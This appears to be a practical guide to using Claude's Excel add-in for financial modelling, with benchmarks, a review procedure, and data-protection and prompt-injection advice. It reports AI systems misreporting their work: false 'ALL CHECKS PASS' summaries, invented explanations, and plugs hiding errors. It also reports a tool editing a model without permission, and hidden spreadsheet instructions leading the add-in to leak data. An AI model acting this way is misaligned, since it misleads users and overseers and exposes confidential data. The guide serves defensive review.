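| Past | Past | 11 × 50 | 550 |
| Forecast | Forecast | 8.8 × 60 | 528 |
| Past | Forecast | 11 × 60 | 660 |
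| Forecast | Past | 8.8 × 50 | 440 |
| Past for A and B, forecast for C and D | Past | 9.8 × 50 | 490 |

The first two answers are valid and differ by only 4%, but the next two are wrong, and the higher one is 50% above the lower. If the company has debt, the percentage error in the value of its shares is larger. With net debt of 200, the shares are worth 350 in the first case, but the mismatched cases value them at 460 or 240, an error of 31% in either direction.

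The error in the last row is the hardest to catch because the faulty data makes the four multiples (9, 10, 9.6 and 10) look more consistent than the correct ones. This could happen if Claude found past earnings for two peers in Daloopa and filled the gaps from LSEG.

Claude could mix reported results with consensus estimates even when all the data comes from one provider. Anthropic's *FactSet AI-Ready Data*, for example, lists separate tools for fundamentals, which are reported results, and consensus estimates. Using a single provider does help keep definitions consistent. Anthropic's *Using FactSet for comprehensive financial research* notes that FactSet standardises financial statements so that users can compare companies with different accounting presentations. Another provider may treat items such as restructuring costs or store rents differently, and rents matter a lot for a retailer.

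It is best to have Claude put enterprise value and EBITDA in separate cells and calculate the multiple with a formula. If Claude enters a finished multiple of 9.6, nobody can tell from the cell which earnings it used. Each figure also needs a record beside it, as in these invented entries:

| Record | Peer A | Peer C |
|---|---|---|
| EBITDA | 100 | 125 |
| Currency and unit | US dollars, millions | US dollars, millions |
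| Period | 12 months to 31 October 2026 | 12 months to 31 October 2027 |
| Actual or forecast | Actual | Consensus forecast |
| Definition | As reported, after store rents | Adjusted, before restructuring costs |
| Provider and source | Daloopa, link to the filing | LSEG, estimates data |
| Date retrieved | 4 December 2026 | 4 December 2026 |

These two figures don't belong in the same median because they cover different periods and use different definitions. The retrieval date matters most for forecasts and share prices, since the provider may show a different number a week later. For private companies, the deal date and the stake sold are worth recording too.

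The analyst can ask for all of this in the original request:

> Use only FactSet. For each of the four peers on the Comps sheet, get the current enterprise value and EBITDA for the past 12 months. Put them in separate cells and calculate the multiple with a formula. Beside each figure, add the currency, unit, period end date, definition, source and today's date. If FactSet doesn't have a figure, leave the cell blank and tell me.

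The last sentence is meant to stop Claude from filling a gap with another provider's number. PitchBook also advises naming the provider, but it goes too far in promising that the phrase "Using PitchBook data as the source" ensures a response with only its data. Claude can misapply that instruction, so the analyst still has to check the source column.

### Connectors on other clouds and custom connectors

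Analysts whose firms run the add-in through another company's cloud, such as Amazon Bedrock, have no connector directory and can use only the connectors that an administrator has configured.

The add-in also contacts the connector's server directly from the analyst's computer, not through Anthropic's proxy, and that server has to accept requests from the add-in's web address. If a data provider's server rejects them, an administrator can't fix the problem alone, so it is worth testing each connector before the firm pays for a licence.

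The alternatives to connectors may also be unavailable. The add-in has no web search on Bedrock, and it can't run code on Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. If a bank's administrator hasn't set up any connectors, an analyst using Bedrock would have to rely on uploaded filings and the data provider's own plug-in.

With a Claude account, the add-in also accepts custom connectors, which an organisation's owner can add by entering a server's address. Anthropic's *Using LSEG for financial market data analysis* tells owners to add LSEG's official server this way, but the same form also accepts servers that nobody at the organisation has checked. Anthropic warns users to review custom connectors before enabling them, partly because a connector may expose confidential data.

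The reviewer should get the address directly from the provider and find out whether the tools only read data or can also send and change it. One review may not be enough, because developers can change their tools later. Anthropic's tutorial on Moody's describes a tool called getEntityRatingDrivers, but the current directory lists getEntityCreditUpgradeDowngradeFactors instead. That change looks harmless, but a new tool that can send data would need another review.

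## Checking a financial model that Claude has built or changed

A three-statement model links a company's income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement in one spreadsheet, so a change to one carries through to the others. Wall Street Prep, which trains investment bankers, has its trainee analysts build one as an exercise. In early 2026 it gave the exercise to Claude in Excel, Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Shortcut, a start-up's specialist Excel add-in.

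### How Claude did on the trainees' exercise

All four tools got the same prompt. It asked for a model of Apple with three years of results and four years of forecasts, using the latest annual report, a press release and consensus estimates. The tools had to find this data themselves and cite their sources. Feldman (2026), in *Ranking the Best AI Tools for Financial Modeling (2026)*, gives the scores out of 10, on the scale that the company uses for analysts:

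| | Claude | Shortcut | Copilot | ChatGPT | Low-ranked analyst | Top analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation and speed | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Formatting | 5 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Accuracy of historical data and assumptions | 3 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| Sources and comments | 7 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Assumptions flow through formulas | 6 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Income statement forecast | 8 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
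| Circularity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Balance sheet and links | 5 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| **Average** | **5.5** | **5.9** | **4.4** | **2.5** | **6.4** | **9.4** |

Claude took about 15 minutes, compared with two to three hours for a strong analyst. It asked sensible questions first, such as whether to use consensus forecasts or management's own. But its average overstates how well it did on everything else, because speed is one of the eight scores. Without speed, Claude's average falls to 4.9 and the low-ranked analyst's rises to 7.1, so the gap grows from 0.9 points to 2.3.

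All four tools scored zero for circularity because none modelled how interest depends on a company's debt and cash, which in turn depend on the interest it pays. Claude's next-worst result was for historical data, where many line items were slightly wrong but still added up to the correct subtotals. Claude also had the highest score of the four tools for sources and comments, so a well-documented figure was no more likely to be right.

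The test was limited to one company and one graded attempt per tool. Claude ran on Opus 4.6 and had to search for data online without connectors. It made fewer mistakes on an ungraded second attempt but still produced bad data. Wall Street Prep also sells modelling courses and advice on AI tools, so it benefits if readers conclude that they still need training. It did publish the prompt and the finished workbooks, so readers can check the grading.

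### Two smaller trials

In January 2026, when the add-in ran on Opus 4.5, Craig Stirk, who runs a consultancy, tried it for the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW). *Using the Claude add-in for Excel* (Stirk, 2026) reports that a request to "create a financial model" usually produced only a simple income statement. The results were much better when he asked for three linked statements or named the ICAEW's spreadsheet principles, such as keeping inputs apart from calculations.

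Claude sometimes created circular references by mistake in its more complex workbooks. When Stirk asked it to fix them, it sometimes failed, and in a few cases it invented an explanation. Stirk also had it search a workbook for hard-coded values, meaning numbers typed in where a formula or a reference to an input should be. Claude found one, a harmless conversion from an annual to a monthly interest rate. This is weak evidence of how well it finds errors, because nobody had counted how many the workbook contained.

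Career Principles' *Testing 4 of the Best AI Tools in Excel* describes a better check of that skill. Its author planted hard-coded values and a couple of formula errors in a financial model, then asked Claude, Copilot, ChatGPT and Tracelight to find them. Claude found them all in just over two minutes, though it reported them in a long, dense list. ChatGPT took 34 seconds but changed the model without permission, and Copilot had produced nothing after ten minutes. Tracelight, which sponsored the article, came first overall. The article omits the number of errors and whether Claude flagged any correct cells.

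In another task, the author uploaded Amazon's annual report and asked for its balance sheet. Claude got the numbers right this time, which suggests that much of the trouble with Apple came from searching for the data. But it typed in the subtotals instead of calculating them with formulas.

### Whether later models do better

Later Claude models build better spreadsheets. On Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), whose tasks would each take an expert at least five hours, Sonnet 4.6 scored 60%, Sonnet 5.5 scored 76% and Fable 5.1 scored 77%. Vals AI tested the models with its own software rather than the Excel add-in, and it warns that a high score means substantial but incomplete work.

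The numbers in the workbooks have improved less than that total suggests. When building a workbook from scratch, Sonnet 4.6 passed 82% of the checks on formulas and 58% of those on numbers, while Fable 5.1 passed 89% and 64%. A formula can refer to the right cells and still give the wrong answer if one of those cells contains a wrong value.

One team of researchers has tested the add-in itself in two separate benchmarks. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) found the add-in nearly perfect on tasks of up to medium difficulty. On harder tasks it usually completed the structure but made calculation errors, and on the hardest it often left parts of the workbook unfinished.

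In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) then set 101 new tasks, the longest of which would take an experienced modeller about 33 hours. They tested more than 20 combinations of model and software, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 in the add-in. A workbook passed only if every answer was correct and it broke few of the other 128 rules on things like layout and error checks. The best combination, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in Codex, passed 16% of the tasks. No people took the test, so it's unclear how many would have passed. Judged on correct answers alone, the best system passed 59% of the tasks of medium difficulty or above.

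But the kind of error has changed. Misread instructions or poor professional judgment caused 85% of the Claude and GPT models' wrong answers, while badly built or delivered workbooks caused only 13%. In one task, the systems had to report how much cash had come in, which was $26.4 million, but seven of them reported a share-capital balance of $933.6 million.

So Wall Street Prep's advice to review everything still holds, but a reviewer now has to spend more time checking whether Claude modelled the right thing. *Putting AI to the Test* (2026), by the consultancy Ankura, reached a similar conclusion about simpler business models. Ankura's staff had five tools, including Claude, build three models of a fictional retailer. The tools finished in seven to ten minutes, but none of the results was ready to use. Follow-up requests, which Ankura did not allow, would probably have helped.

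### How these errors escape notice

Suppose the retailer earned 40 from its stores and 60 online, in millions of dollars, and Claude enters 45 and 55:

| Revenue | Annual report | Workbook | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores | 40 | 45 | +5 |
| Online | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A check on the starting total passes. But if the analyst expects store revenue to stay flat and online revenue to grow by 20% a year, the forecast for year five should be 40 + 149.3, or 189.3. The workbook shows 45 + 136.9, or 181.9, which is 4% too low.

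Comparing the lines and ignoring the signs of the differences catches this. With the report's figures in B2 and B3 and the workbook's in C2 and C3, =SUMPRODUCT(ABS(C2:C3-B2:B3)) gives 10 instead of 0. Someone other than Claude has to enter the report's figures, or the same mistake may end up in both columns.

Hard-coded numbers, as in the terminal value example, look right until an input changes. Yen and colleagues found that the add-in had written 0.26 into a formula for overheads as a share of revenue, although the workbook had an assumptions table for such figures.

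A balancing figure, or plug, is more dangerous because it makes a broken model look sound. Say the retailer has cash of 100 and equipment of 200, funded by 300 of debt and equity. It then spends 20 of its cash on equipment, which should leave cash of 80 and equipment of 220. If the link to cash is missing, the workbook still shows cash of 100, and the balance sheet is out by 20. If Excel calculates a line called "other liabilities" as the difference between the two sides, that line fills the gap and the balance check passes, but the model still includes 20 of cash that the company has already spent. All four tools in the Apple test used plugs. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) found that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 often made balance sheets balance with implausible, invented values.

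False explanations can appear in the workbook as well as in the chat. Poeltl and colleagues describe a workbook in which Fable 5.1 had labelled figures "rounded to $0.01", although none of the 12,483 formulas below rounded anything. In another workbook, Opus 5 wrote "ALL CHECKS PASS" on the summary sheet while the debt calculations contained #NAME? errors. Both workbooks came from the Excel add-in.

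A reader can also mistake a reasonable guess for a fact. In Anthropic's tutorial *How to use Claude in Excel for accounting*, Claude adds September's revenue entries by copying the 80/12/8 split between three categories from July and August. The accountant would still need September's records to check that split.

### A review procedure

The order of these steps matters, because there is little point in testing formulas that use the wrong data.

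1. **Save a copy before Claude starts.** The finance chief behind Lauren Pearl Consulting's *Okay... I was wrong* (2026) lost data after asking the add-in to roll back its changes. When Claude has finished, ask it what it added, which formulas it extended and which assumptions are new, as Anthropic's *Understand and extend an inherited spreadsheet* suggests. Compare its answer with the saved copy, because highlighting and cell links only help with changes that Claude reports.
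2. **Compare the assumptions with the request.** Check the periods, units and definitions, and whether each answer should be a balance or a change over time. This takes a few minutes and targets the most common error in recent models.
3. **Reconcile every historical line with the filing.** A sample isn't enough here, since two offsetting errors affect only two lines. Upload the filing at the start so that Claude doesn't have to search for it.
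4. **Recalculate the workbook in Excel and count the errors.** Ctrl+Alt+F9 forces a full recalculation on Windows, and =SUMPRODUCT(--ISERROR(A1:Z500)) counts the error cells in that range. Don't rely on the model's own summary. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) describes an agent, running on a different company's model, that announced "All final checks passed!" about a workbook with 14 Excel errors. A summary that only counts cells containing "FAIL" will miss a check that has itself broken and shows #VALUE!.
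5. **Look for numbers where formulas belong.** In the forecast columns, Excel's Go To Special command can select all constants. It won't find a number inside a formula, such as =G4*8%, so also switch on Show Formulas and read along each row. A formula that differs from its neighbours needs a reason.
6. **Find and remove the plugs.** Look for any line that Excel calculates as the difference between two totals, and set it to zero in a spare copy. If the balance sheet no longer balances, trace the gap to the missing link. A credit line that grows when cash runs short can be legitimate, but the model should calculate the shortfall explicitly.
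7. **Change some inputs, after writing down what should happen.** With zero growth, revenue should stay flat. Large changes to single periods are useful too. Yen and colleagues found a case where Claude added up the wrong four quarters but got the right answer because the quarters were so similar. If five quarters are all 25, any four add up to 100. Raise the latest to 35, and the total for the past four quarters should be 110. If it stays at 100, the formula has missed the latest quarter.
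8. **Compare the main results with something outside the workbook,** such as a competitor's margins or the size of the market. Claude's own checks often compare the model only with itself. One system in Poeltl and colleagues' test let the share of customers using a product grow past 100%, which made the market about 50 times too large.
9. **Have a named person sign off the final version.** That person should be able to explain the main assumptions without asking Claude. If Claude edits the file afterwards, repeat the steps that the edit could affect.

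Another Claude session can do a first pass over steps 4 to 6, and the planted-error test suggests it would find many errors, but it should not be the only reviewer. Krumdick and colleagues found that an AI grader consistently rated AI-built models more highly than human experts did, even with a detailed marking scheme. Poeltl and colleagues' AI judge missed 11% of the faults that experts identified, even though it had a correct version of each workbook to compare against.

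### When the time saved is worth it

In the Apple test, Claude saved a strong analyst roughly 1.75 to 2.75 hours of building. The analyst saves time overall only if checking and repairs take less than that. Feldman thought auditing the historical data cell by cell would take longer than entering it by hand, which removes much of the benefit.

Claude can save more time on larger financial models, but the risk is also greater. In Krumdick and colleagues' test, human experts took 18.3 hours on average to build a model, while Opus 4.6, working outside the Excel add-in, took 0.71 hours. But the graders judged that six of Opus's ten models would be quicker to rebuild than to fix, compared with one of the ten built by people. Grading took more than 2.5 hours per task. If reviewing a model takes 2.5 hours, building and checking all ten with Opus takes about 32 hours, and rebuilding six by hand takes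 another 110. People would need 183 hours to build all ten, so using Opus saves time only if repairing the other four takes less than 41 hours, or about ten hours each. This rough estimate slightly understates the saving because models built by people need checking too. Newer Claude models should also need fewer rebuilds.

The trade is best where checking the work is much quicker than doing it:

| Task | What checking involves | Is it worth it? |
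|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in someone else's model | Looking at each cell that Claude flags | Yes, as an extra reviewer |
| Formatting, charts and dashboards | Mostly looking at the result | Yes |
| Writing a guide to a workbook | Reading it against the formulas | Yes, if the reader knows the model |
| Copying a statement from an uploaded filing | Comparing it with one page | Yes |
| Drafting a standard three-statement model | The full procedure above | Usually, if the analyst supplies the data |
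| Finding years of historical data online | Looking up every number again | No |
| Modelling a debt-funded buyout | Tracing long chains of linked calculations | Only for an expert who could build it alone |

Pearl reached much the same view after using the add-in with Opus 4.7. Pearl found it clearly better than working by hand for formatting, dashboards and edits that involve a lot of typing. The gain was less certain for other work, because Claude changed so much so quickly that checking took longer than it would if users had only their own work to check.

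Reusing a model saves checking time, because the firm has to check the formulas thoroughly only once and can then concentrate on each quarter's new data. To be reusable, the model has to accept new periods without a rebuild. Poeltl and colleagues found that AI-built models often had a fixed timeline, so it is worth asking Claude at the start to set all the dates from a single input cell, and then changing that cell as part of step 7.

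## Protecting confidential data when using the Excel add-in

Suppose the retailer workbook also has a sheet called "Bid", with the price the analyst's client plans to offer for the company. Claude can explain the revenue forecast without reading that sheet, but it decides which cells to read, so the analyst can't be sure the price will stay in the workbook.

### What leaves the workbook and where it goes

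The add-in sends the sheet names before Claude reads any cells, so Anthropic would receive the name "Bid" with the analyst's first question, whatever the question was about. The add-in would send the price only if Claude read its cell, but it would then send the price again with each new question, as part of the conversation.

| Data | Where it goes | How long it stays there |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, answers, attached files and the cells Claude reads | Anthropic, or the cloud provider the firm has chosen | Anthropic normally deletes it within 30 days |
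| Requests to a connector | The data provider, through Anthropic's proxy | Depends on the provider |
| Chat history, including attached files | The user's device | Until the user deletes it or newer chats replace it |
| Claude Log sheet, if switched on | The workbook | Until someone deletes the sheet |
| A random file identifier | The workbook | Stays in the file, including copies |

The 30-day limit has exceptions. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company keeps conversations for up to two years if its automated systems flag them as breaking its usage policy. It keeps data submitted with feedback for five years, so it is best not to click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in a confidential conversation.

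Pro and Max users also have a setting that lets Anthropic use their chats to improve its models. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, if the setting is on, the company may keep the data for up to five years without the user's identity attached. Anthropic's page for the add-in refers everyone to the rules for business customers, though, so it is unclear which retention period applies to a Pro user in Excel. Users can avoid this uncertainty by turning the setting off.

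Clearing the chat history deletes only the copy on the device. That copy was limited to the 50 most recent conversations for each user in each Office application, with no expiry by age, according to Anthropic's *Data storage and retention* (July 2026). The add-in also stores unencrypted sign-in credentials on the device. Other standard accounts on the computer can't read them, but administrator accounts can.

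Anthropic still documents the Claude Log, though not on the main help page. Its rows summarise what the user asked and what Claude did, so a client who reads them could learn more than the analyst intended. Switching the log on in one workbook also switches it on in any others the analyst opens with the same browser profile. The file identifier contains no conversation text, but it shows that someone has used the add-in with the file.

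Anthropic also collects usage data. Until 23 September 2026, its server passed some of this data, including the text of comments users wrote when rating answers, to Segment, an outside analytics company.

### What changed between February and December 2026

| | February 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | Lost at the end of a session | Saved on the device |
| Firm's own retention settings | Not applied | Not applied |
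| Claude Enterprise audit logs | Add-in not included | Add-in not included |
| Compliance API | Add-in not included | Included for Enterprise customers who enable it |
| Blocking by sensitivity label | Not offered | Available on Enterprise plans |

The add-in keeps data for 30 days, even if the firm sets a shorter retention period in Claude. The firm therefore can't use the add-in with a client's data if the contract requires deletion after seven days.

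The Compliance API lets a firm download records of how its staff use Claude. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, the Excel records contain users' prompts, Claude's text answers, and the tool calls with their results. By default, the API cuts each tool result to 10,000 bytes, though the firm can ask for up to about one megabyte. At 60 characters a row, the default limit covers about 170 of the retailer's 10,000 rows of sales data. PDFs and images appear only as placeholders.

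Anthropic doesn't provide records of Excel sessions covered by a zero-data-retention agreement, or of any Excel sessions at organisations that have switched on its settings for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law.

These records help a firm investigate a leak but don't prevent one. calebamcdowell's *Extending Purview Into Enterprise Claude and Enterprise ChatGPT* makes the same point about the link between the Compliance API and Purview, Microsoft's data-protection system.

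Many firms use Purview to label files as, say, "Confidential" or "Public". Enterprise customers can now choose which labels to block. Claude won't work with workbooks that have those labels or upload attachments that have them. It also won't work with a workbook if it can't read the label. This prevents some leaks, but it doesn't protect a confidential workbook that somebody has labelled "Public".

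Microsoft has a similar setting, BlockContentAnalysisServices. *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) describes it as a way to stop Microsoft 365 Copilot and other services from processing a file's content. Administrators should set up blocking in Claude separately.

### Whether Pluto Security's criticisms still hold

Pluto Security published its report on the add-ins in mid-2026, before some of these changes.

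| Pluto Security's claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Excel sends cells only when Claude reads them | Consistent with Anthropic's documentation |
| Microsoft's audit tools don't see the traffic | Still true of the traffic itself, but Enterprise customers can get records from Anthropic |
| Claude's audit logs and Compliance API leave out the add-in | Still true of the audit logs, but out of date for the Compliance API |
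| Anthropic keeps the data for at least 30 days | Misleading, because Anthropic says it deletes data within 30 days, with exceptions |
| Anthropic may keep Pro and Max data for five years | Possible if the user allows model improvement; the documentation is still unclear |
| Connectors on the user's account also work in the add-in | Still true |

Anthropic told Pluto Security that the add-ins work as designed. Pluto Security doesn't dispute this, but says that typical users, especially those without a technical background, don't understand what this design means for their data.

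The reply is strongest for Word, where Pluto Security found that the add-in sent the entire document with every prompt, even when asked to do an unrelated sum. An analyst who asks about revenue in Excel presumably expects Claude to read the revenue figures, but may not expect it to also open the Bid sheet, or to receive the whole valuation memo when the work moves to Word.

### Why imported spreadsheets are risky

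Claude can mistake an instruction hidden in a cell, formula or comment for the user's request. The risk doesn't depend on who created the workbook, because an analyst might paste a table of industry growth rates from a website into a previously safe workbook.

Excel formulas can leak data without anyone emailing the file. Some contact an outside server whenever they calculate, and the request can include information from the workbook.

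In tests Anthropic reported in February, the add-in could leak data through formulas, web searches or access to files. It could also alter records and, if the user let it act unchecked, delete data across several sheets. PromptArmor's *CellShock* reported in November 2025 that hidden instructions in imported data could make the add-in send confidential figures to an outsider.

### What the confirmation prompts cover

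The add-in asks the user to approve risky operations. Anthropic's current page doesn't say which formulas count, but in February it listed these:

| Type of formula | Examples | Why it is risky |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching outside data | WEBSERVICE, STOCKHISTORY, TRANSLATE, CUBE functions | Contacts another server |
| Importing outside data | IMPORTDATA, IMPORTXML, FILTERXML | Can bring in untrusted content |
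| Dynamic references | INDIRECT | Builds a cell address from text, which hides what the formula reads |
| Running commands | DDE | Communicates with another program |
| Running code | CALL, EVALUATE, FORMULA | Can run outside code or turn text into a formula |
| Files and images | IMAGE, FILES, FOPEN, FWRITE | Reads or writes files, or loads a picture from a web address |
| System information | INFO, RTD, REGISTER.ID | Reveals details of the computer or connects to another program |

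Some of these functions have ordinary uses. Many older spreadsheet models, for example, use INDIRECT to switch between scenarios. The analyst should approve a prompt only if the formula is part of what they asked for and they recognise any web address in it. If they asked for a growth rate and Claude tries to insert an image, they should refuse.

The prompts are an incomplete defence. Anthropic improved the warning after PromptArmor's report, but when PromptArmor retested it, the warning did not always appear. The prompts also mostly cover formulas that could leak data or run something. Changing a discount rate from 8% to 7% requires none of those formulas, so the overwrite warning and the saved copy of the workbook matter more for that kind of tampering.

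### How often prompt injection succeeds

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 4.6 reports results from attack tests on coding, computer use and web browsing, but not on the Excel add-in. For coding and computer use, Anthropic used Shade, a tool from the security company Gray Swan that adapts its attacks to get past the model. With extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 12.0% of the time in computer use and 0.0% in coding. Anthropic's extra safeguards reduced the computer-use rate to 8.0%.

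In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 compared the new model with Sonnet 4.6. The table gives the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked. The models used extended thinking except where marked.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Extra safeguards | Sonnet 4.6, February | Sonnet 4.6, June | Sonnet 5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | No | 0.0% | 90.0% | 17.5% |
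| Coding | 200 | Yes | 0.0% | 80.0% | 12.5% |
| Computer use | 200 | No | 42.9% | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| Computer use | 200 | Yes | 50.0% | 64.3% | 28.6% |
| Browser | 10 | No | 1.3% | 76.0% | 7.0% |
| Browser | 10 | Yes | 0.5% (without extended thinking) | 5.4% | 0.0% |

The browser result for Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.3% in February to 76.0% in June because Anthropic used stronger attacks, not because the model got worse. For coding, Anthropic had also trained the attacker against a group of models that included Sonnet 4.6, which makes the comparison with Sonnet 5 unfair. A low score means that the attacks in that test mostly failed, but it is much weaker evidence about attacks that nobody has tried yet.

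The computer-use percentages come from only 14 scenarios, so a single scenario was enough to make the safeguards appear counterproductive in February. Some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. In eight of the 14, all 200 attempts failed, which would almost certainly not have happened if every attempt had had a 12% chance of success.

A separate contest, in which expert attackers competed for prizes, was closer to how the add-in works because it included attacks on models that were using tools. In the tool-use scenarios, 0.83% of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.35% against Sonnet 5. Anthropic ran its models in the contest without the extra protections in its products.

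Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, did better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released newer models. None of these figures measures the risk of opening a malicious spreadsheet. Real attackers usually can't practise on the exact task they are targeting, which lowers the risk, but a firm may open thousands of outside files a year.

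The safest choice is a recent model, and no outside content in a workbook with secrets in it.

### Why connectors widen the exposure

If the analyst has connected Gmail or Slack to Claude for other work, those connectors are also available in Excel. A spreadsheet could then contain a hidden instruction for Claude to send a message, not just insert a formula. An email that Claude reads through Gmail can also contain a hidden instruction about the open workbook.

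The limits in the add-in's standing instructions don't prevent this. Anthropic told Pluto Security that this text was product guidance, not a security control. Disconnecting Gmail is a security control because Claude can't call a tool it doesn't have.

A connector that can only look up share prices is less dangerous than one that can send messages, but its requests still go to a data provider outside the firm. If the firm looks up one small company every day for a week, the provider might infer that the firm is interested in buying it.

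### Setting up the add-in as an individual

1. Check that your employer and any client agreement allow you to use Claude with the data. Sign in with your work account if you have one, because a personal account puts the conversation outside your employer's controls.
2. On a Pro or Max plan, turn off the setting that lets Anthropic use your chats to improve its models.
3. Disconnect any connector that you don't need, starting with those that can send messages or change files.
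4. Make a copy of the workbook and delete the sheets that Claude doesn't need. If other sheets refer to them, replace those formulas with their values first. Asking Claude not to read the Bid sheet is weaker protection than removing it, and hiding the sheet in Excel is no substitute either.
5. Keep outside files in a separate workbook. If you need figures from one, copy only the numbers and paste them as values, leaving behind notes, comments and text columns.
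6. Leave the confirmation prompts on and read each one. If Claude proposes something you didn't ask for, refuse it, close the file and tell your security team.
7. Before you send the workbook to anyone, delete the Claude Log sheet if there is one. Then clear the chat history if other people can use your account on that computer.

### Setting up the add-in as an administrator

1. Decide where the data may go. With Claude accounts, it goes to Anthropic. With Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic says the add-in sends prompts to the provider that the firm has chosen. Usage data and error reports still leave the firm on this route, and no setting in the add-in stops them.
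2. If you use Claude accounts for confidential work, choose an Enterprise plan, because label blocking isn't available on Team plans.
3. Have the organisation's Primary Owner switch on the Compliance API under Organization settings > API, as Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API* explains. Do this before staff start using the add-in. Then ask Claude a question about a workbook of invented data and make sure you can retrieve the conversation.
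4. Export any records that you have to keep for longer than 30 days. It is safest not to depend on Anthropic's copy after that.
5. Block the sensitivity labels that Claude must not read, and test this with one labelled workbook and one labelled attachment.
6. Allow only the connectors that staff need, and prefer those that can't send or change anything. PromptArmor also recommends restricting Excel features that contact outside servers, which administrators can do for everyone at once.
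7. If you need a live audit trail, or use another cloud provider, set up an OpenTelemetry collector, a server that receives activity records from the add-in. Anthropic says these normally include prompts and tool results but not the text of Claude's replies. Restrict access to the collector, since it will hold confidential data too, and keep passwords out of the add-in's export settings, which reach every user's browser.
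8. Give each person a separate account on the computer and turn on disk encryption. There is no central setting for how long the add-in keeps local chats, so wipe the user's profile before giving the device to someone else.
9. Start with a small group and tell them plainly that Claude may read any sheet in an open workbook, and that the Word add-in may send the whole document.

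## Letting Claude call tools from code

A developer who connects Claude to a firm's systems through the API can let it request lookups one at a time or write a script that does them all and returns only the relevant results. Anthropic illustrates the difference with a manager who asks which of 20 engineers exceeded their travel budget in the third quarter. The developer's program gives Claude three tools, which list a department's staff and their job levels, fetch a person's expenses for a quarter, and look up the budget for a job level. Each engineer has 50 to 100 expense lines.

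With ordinary tool calling, the developer's program runs each lookup that Claude requests and sends the result back with the conversation so far. Anthropic's *How tool use works* tells developers to repeat this loop until Claude stops asking for tools.

Every result enters the context window, so Claude reads each flight, hotel and meal even though the answer needs only one total per person. Moving data between systems is worse because the data passes through the model twice. In an example from Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, copying the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting from Google Drive to Salesforce could add 50,000 tokens.

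Each call also needs another run of the model, which can take from a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds. Claude can reduce the number of runs by requesting several independent lookups at once, but it still has to read all the results and add up the expenses itself.

Programmatic tool calling reduces both costs, because a script makes the calls and passes on only its output.

### From the request to the answer

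The developer adds the code execution tool to the request and marks each tool that scripts may call. This request shows only the expenses tool, but the other two would take the same form:

```json
{
  "model": "claude-sonnet-4-6",
  "max_tokens": 4096,
  "messages": [{"role": "user",
    "content": "Which engineers exceeded their Q3 travel budget?"}],
  "tools": [
    {"type": "code_execution_20260120", "name": "code_execution"},
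    {"name": "get_expenses",
     "description": "Returns a JSON list of one person's expenses. Each has an amount in dollars and a category: travel, equipment or other.",
     "input_schema": {
       "type": "object",
       "properties": {
         "user_id": {"type": "string"},
         "quarter": {"type": "string"}},
       "required": ["user_id", "quarter"]},
     "allowed_callers": ["code_execution_20260120"]}
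  ]
}
```

Developers use the `allowed_callers` field to mark how Claude should call a tool. If they leave it out, Claude calls the tool directly. Listing both `"direct"` and the code execution version lets Claude choose. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* says the setting guides Claude, so a developer who needs a firm rule should check the `caller` field, which shows whether a call came from a script.

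The task then goes through these steps:

1. **Claude writes a script.** It might look like this:

```python
import asyncio, json

async def call(tool, **inputs):
    return json.loads(await tool(inputs))

staff = await call(get_team_members, department="engineering")
levels = sorted({p["level"] for p in staff})
limits = dict(zip(levels, await asyncio.gather(
    *[call(get_budget_by_level, level=x) for x in levels])))
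claims = await asyncio.gather(
    *[call(get_expenses, user_id=p["id"], quarter="Q3") for p in staff])

for person, lines in zip(staff, claims):
    spent = sum(x["amount"] for x in lines if x["category"] == "travel")
    if spent > limits[person["level"]]["travel_limit"]:
        print(person["name"], spent)
```

2. **The script pauses.** When it reaches the first lookup, the API returns a response with the stop reason `tool_use`, the requested call and the ID of the container in which the script is waiting.
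3. **The developer's program supplies the result.** It runs the lookup on the firm's own systems, then sends the result with the conversation, the container ID and the same list of tools.
4. **The script resumes.** It pauses again for the budgets and again for the expenses. Because `asyncio.gather` starts a group of calls together, the program can answer all 20 expense lookups in one message.
5. **Claude reads the output.** The script prints the names and totals of the people over budget, and Claude uses them to write its answer.

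Code execution supplies the container, a sealed Linux environment with Python 3.11, one processor, 5 GiB of memory and 5 GiB of storage. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, it includes common libraries such as pandas for data analysis and openpyxl for Excel files. The container has no internet access, so the script can't install anything else or contact the expenses system directly. It can only send a request to the developer's program, which contacts the system for it, so the system's passwords can stay with the firm.

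Claude never reads the expense lines, but they still leave the firm because the script processes them in Anthropic's container. Anthropic keeps container data for up to 30 days and excludes the feature from its zero-data-retention arrangements. Developers who can't accept that can run Claude's scripts in their own container, but then they have to build and secure it.

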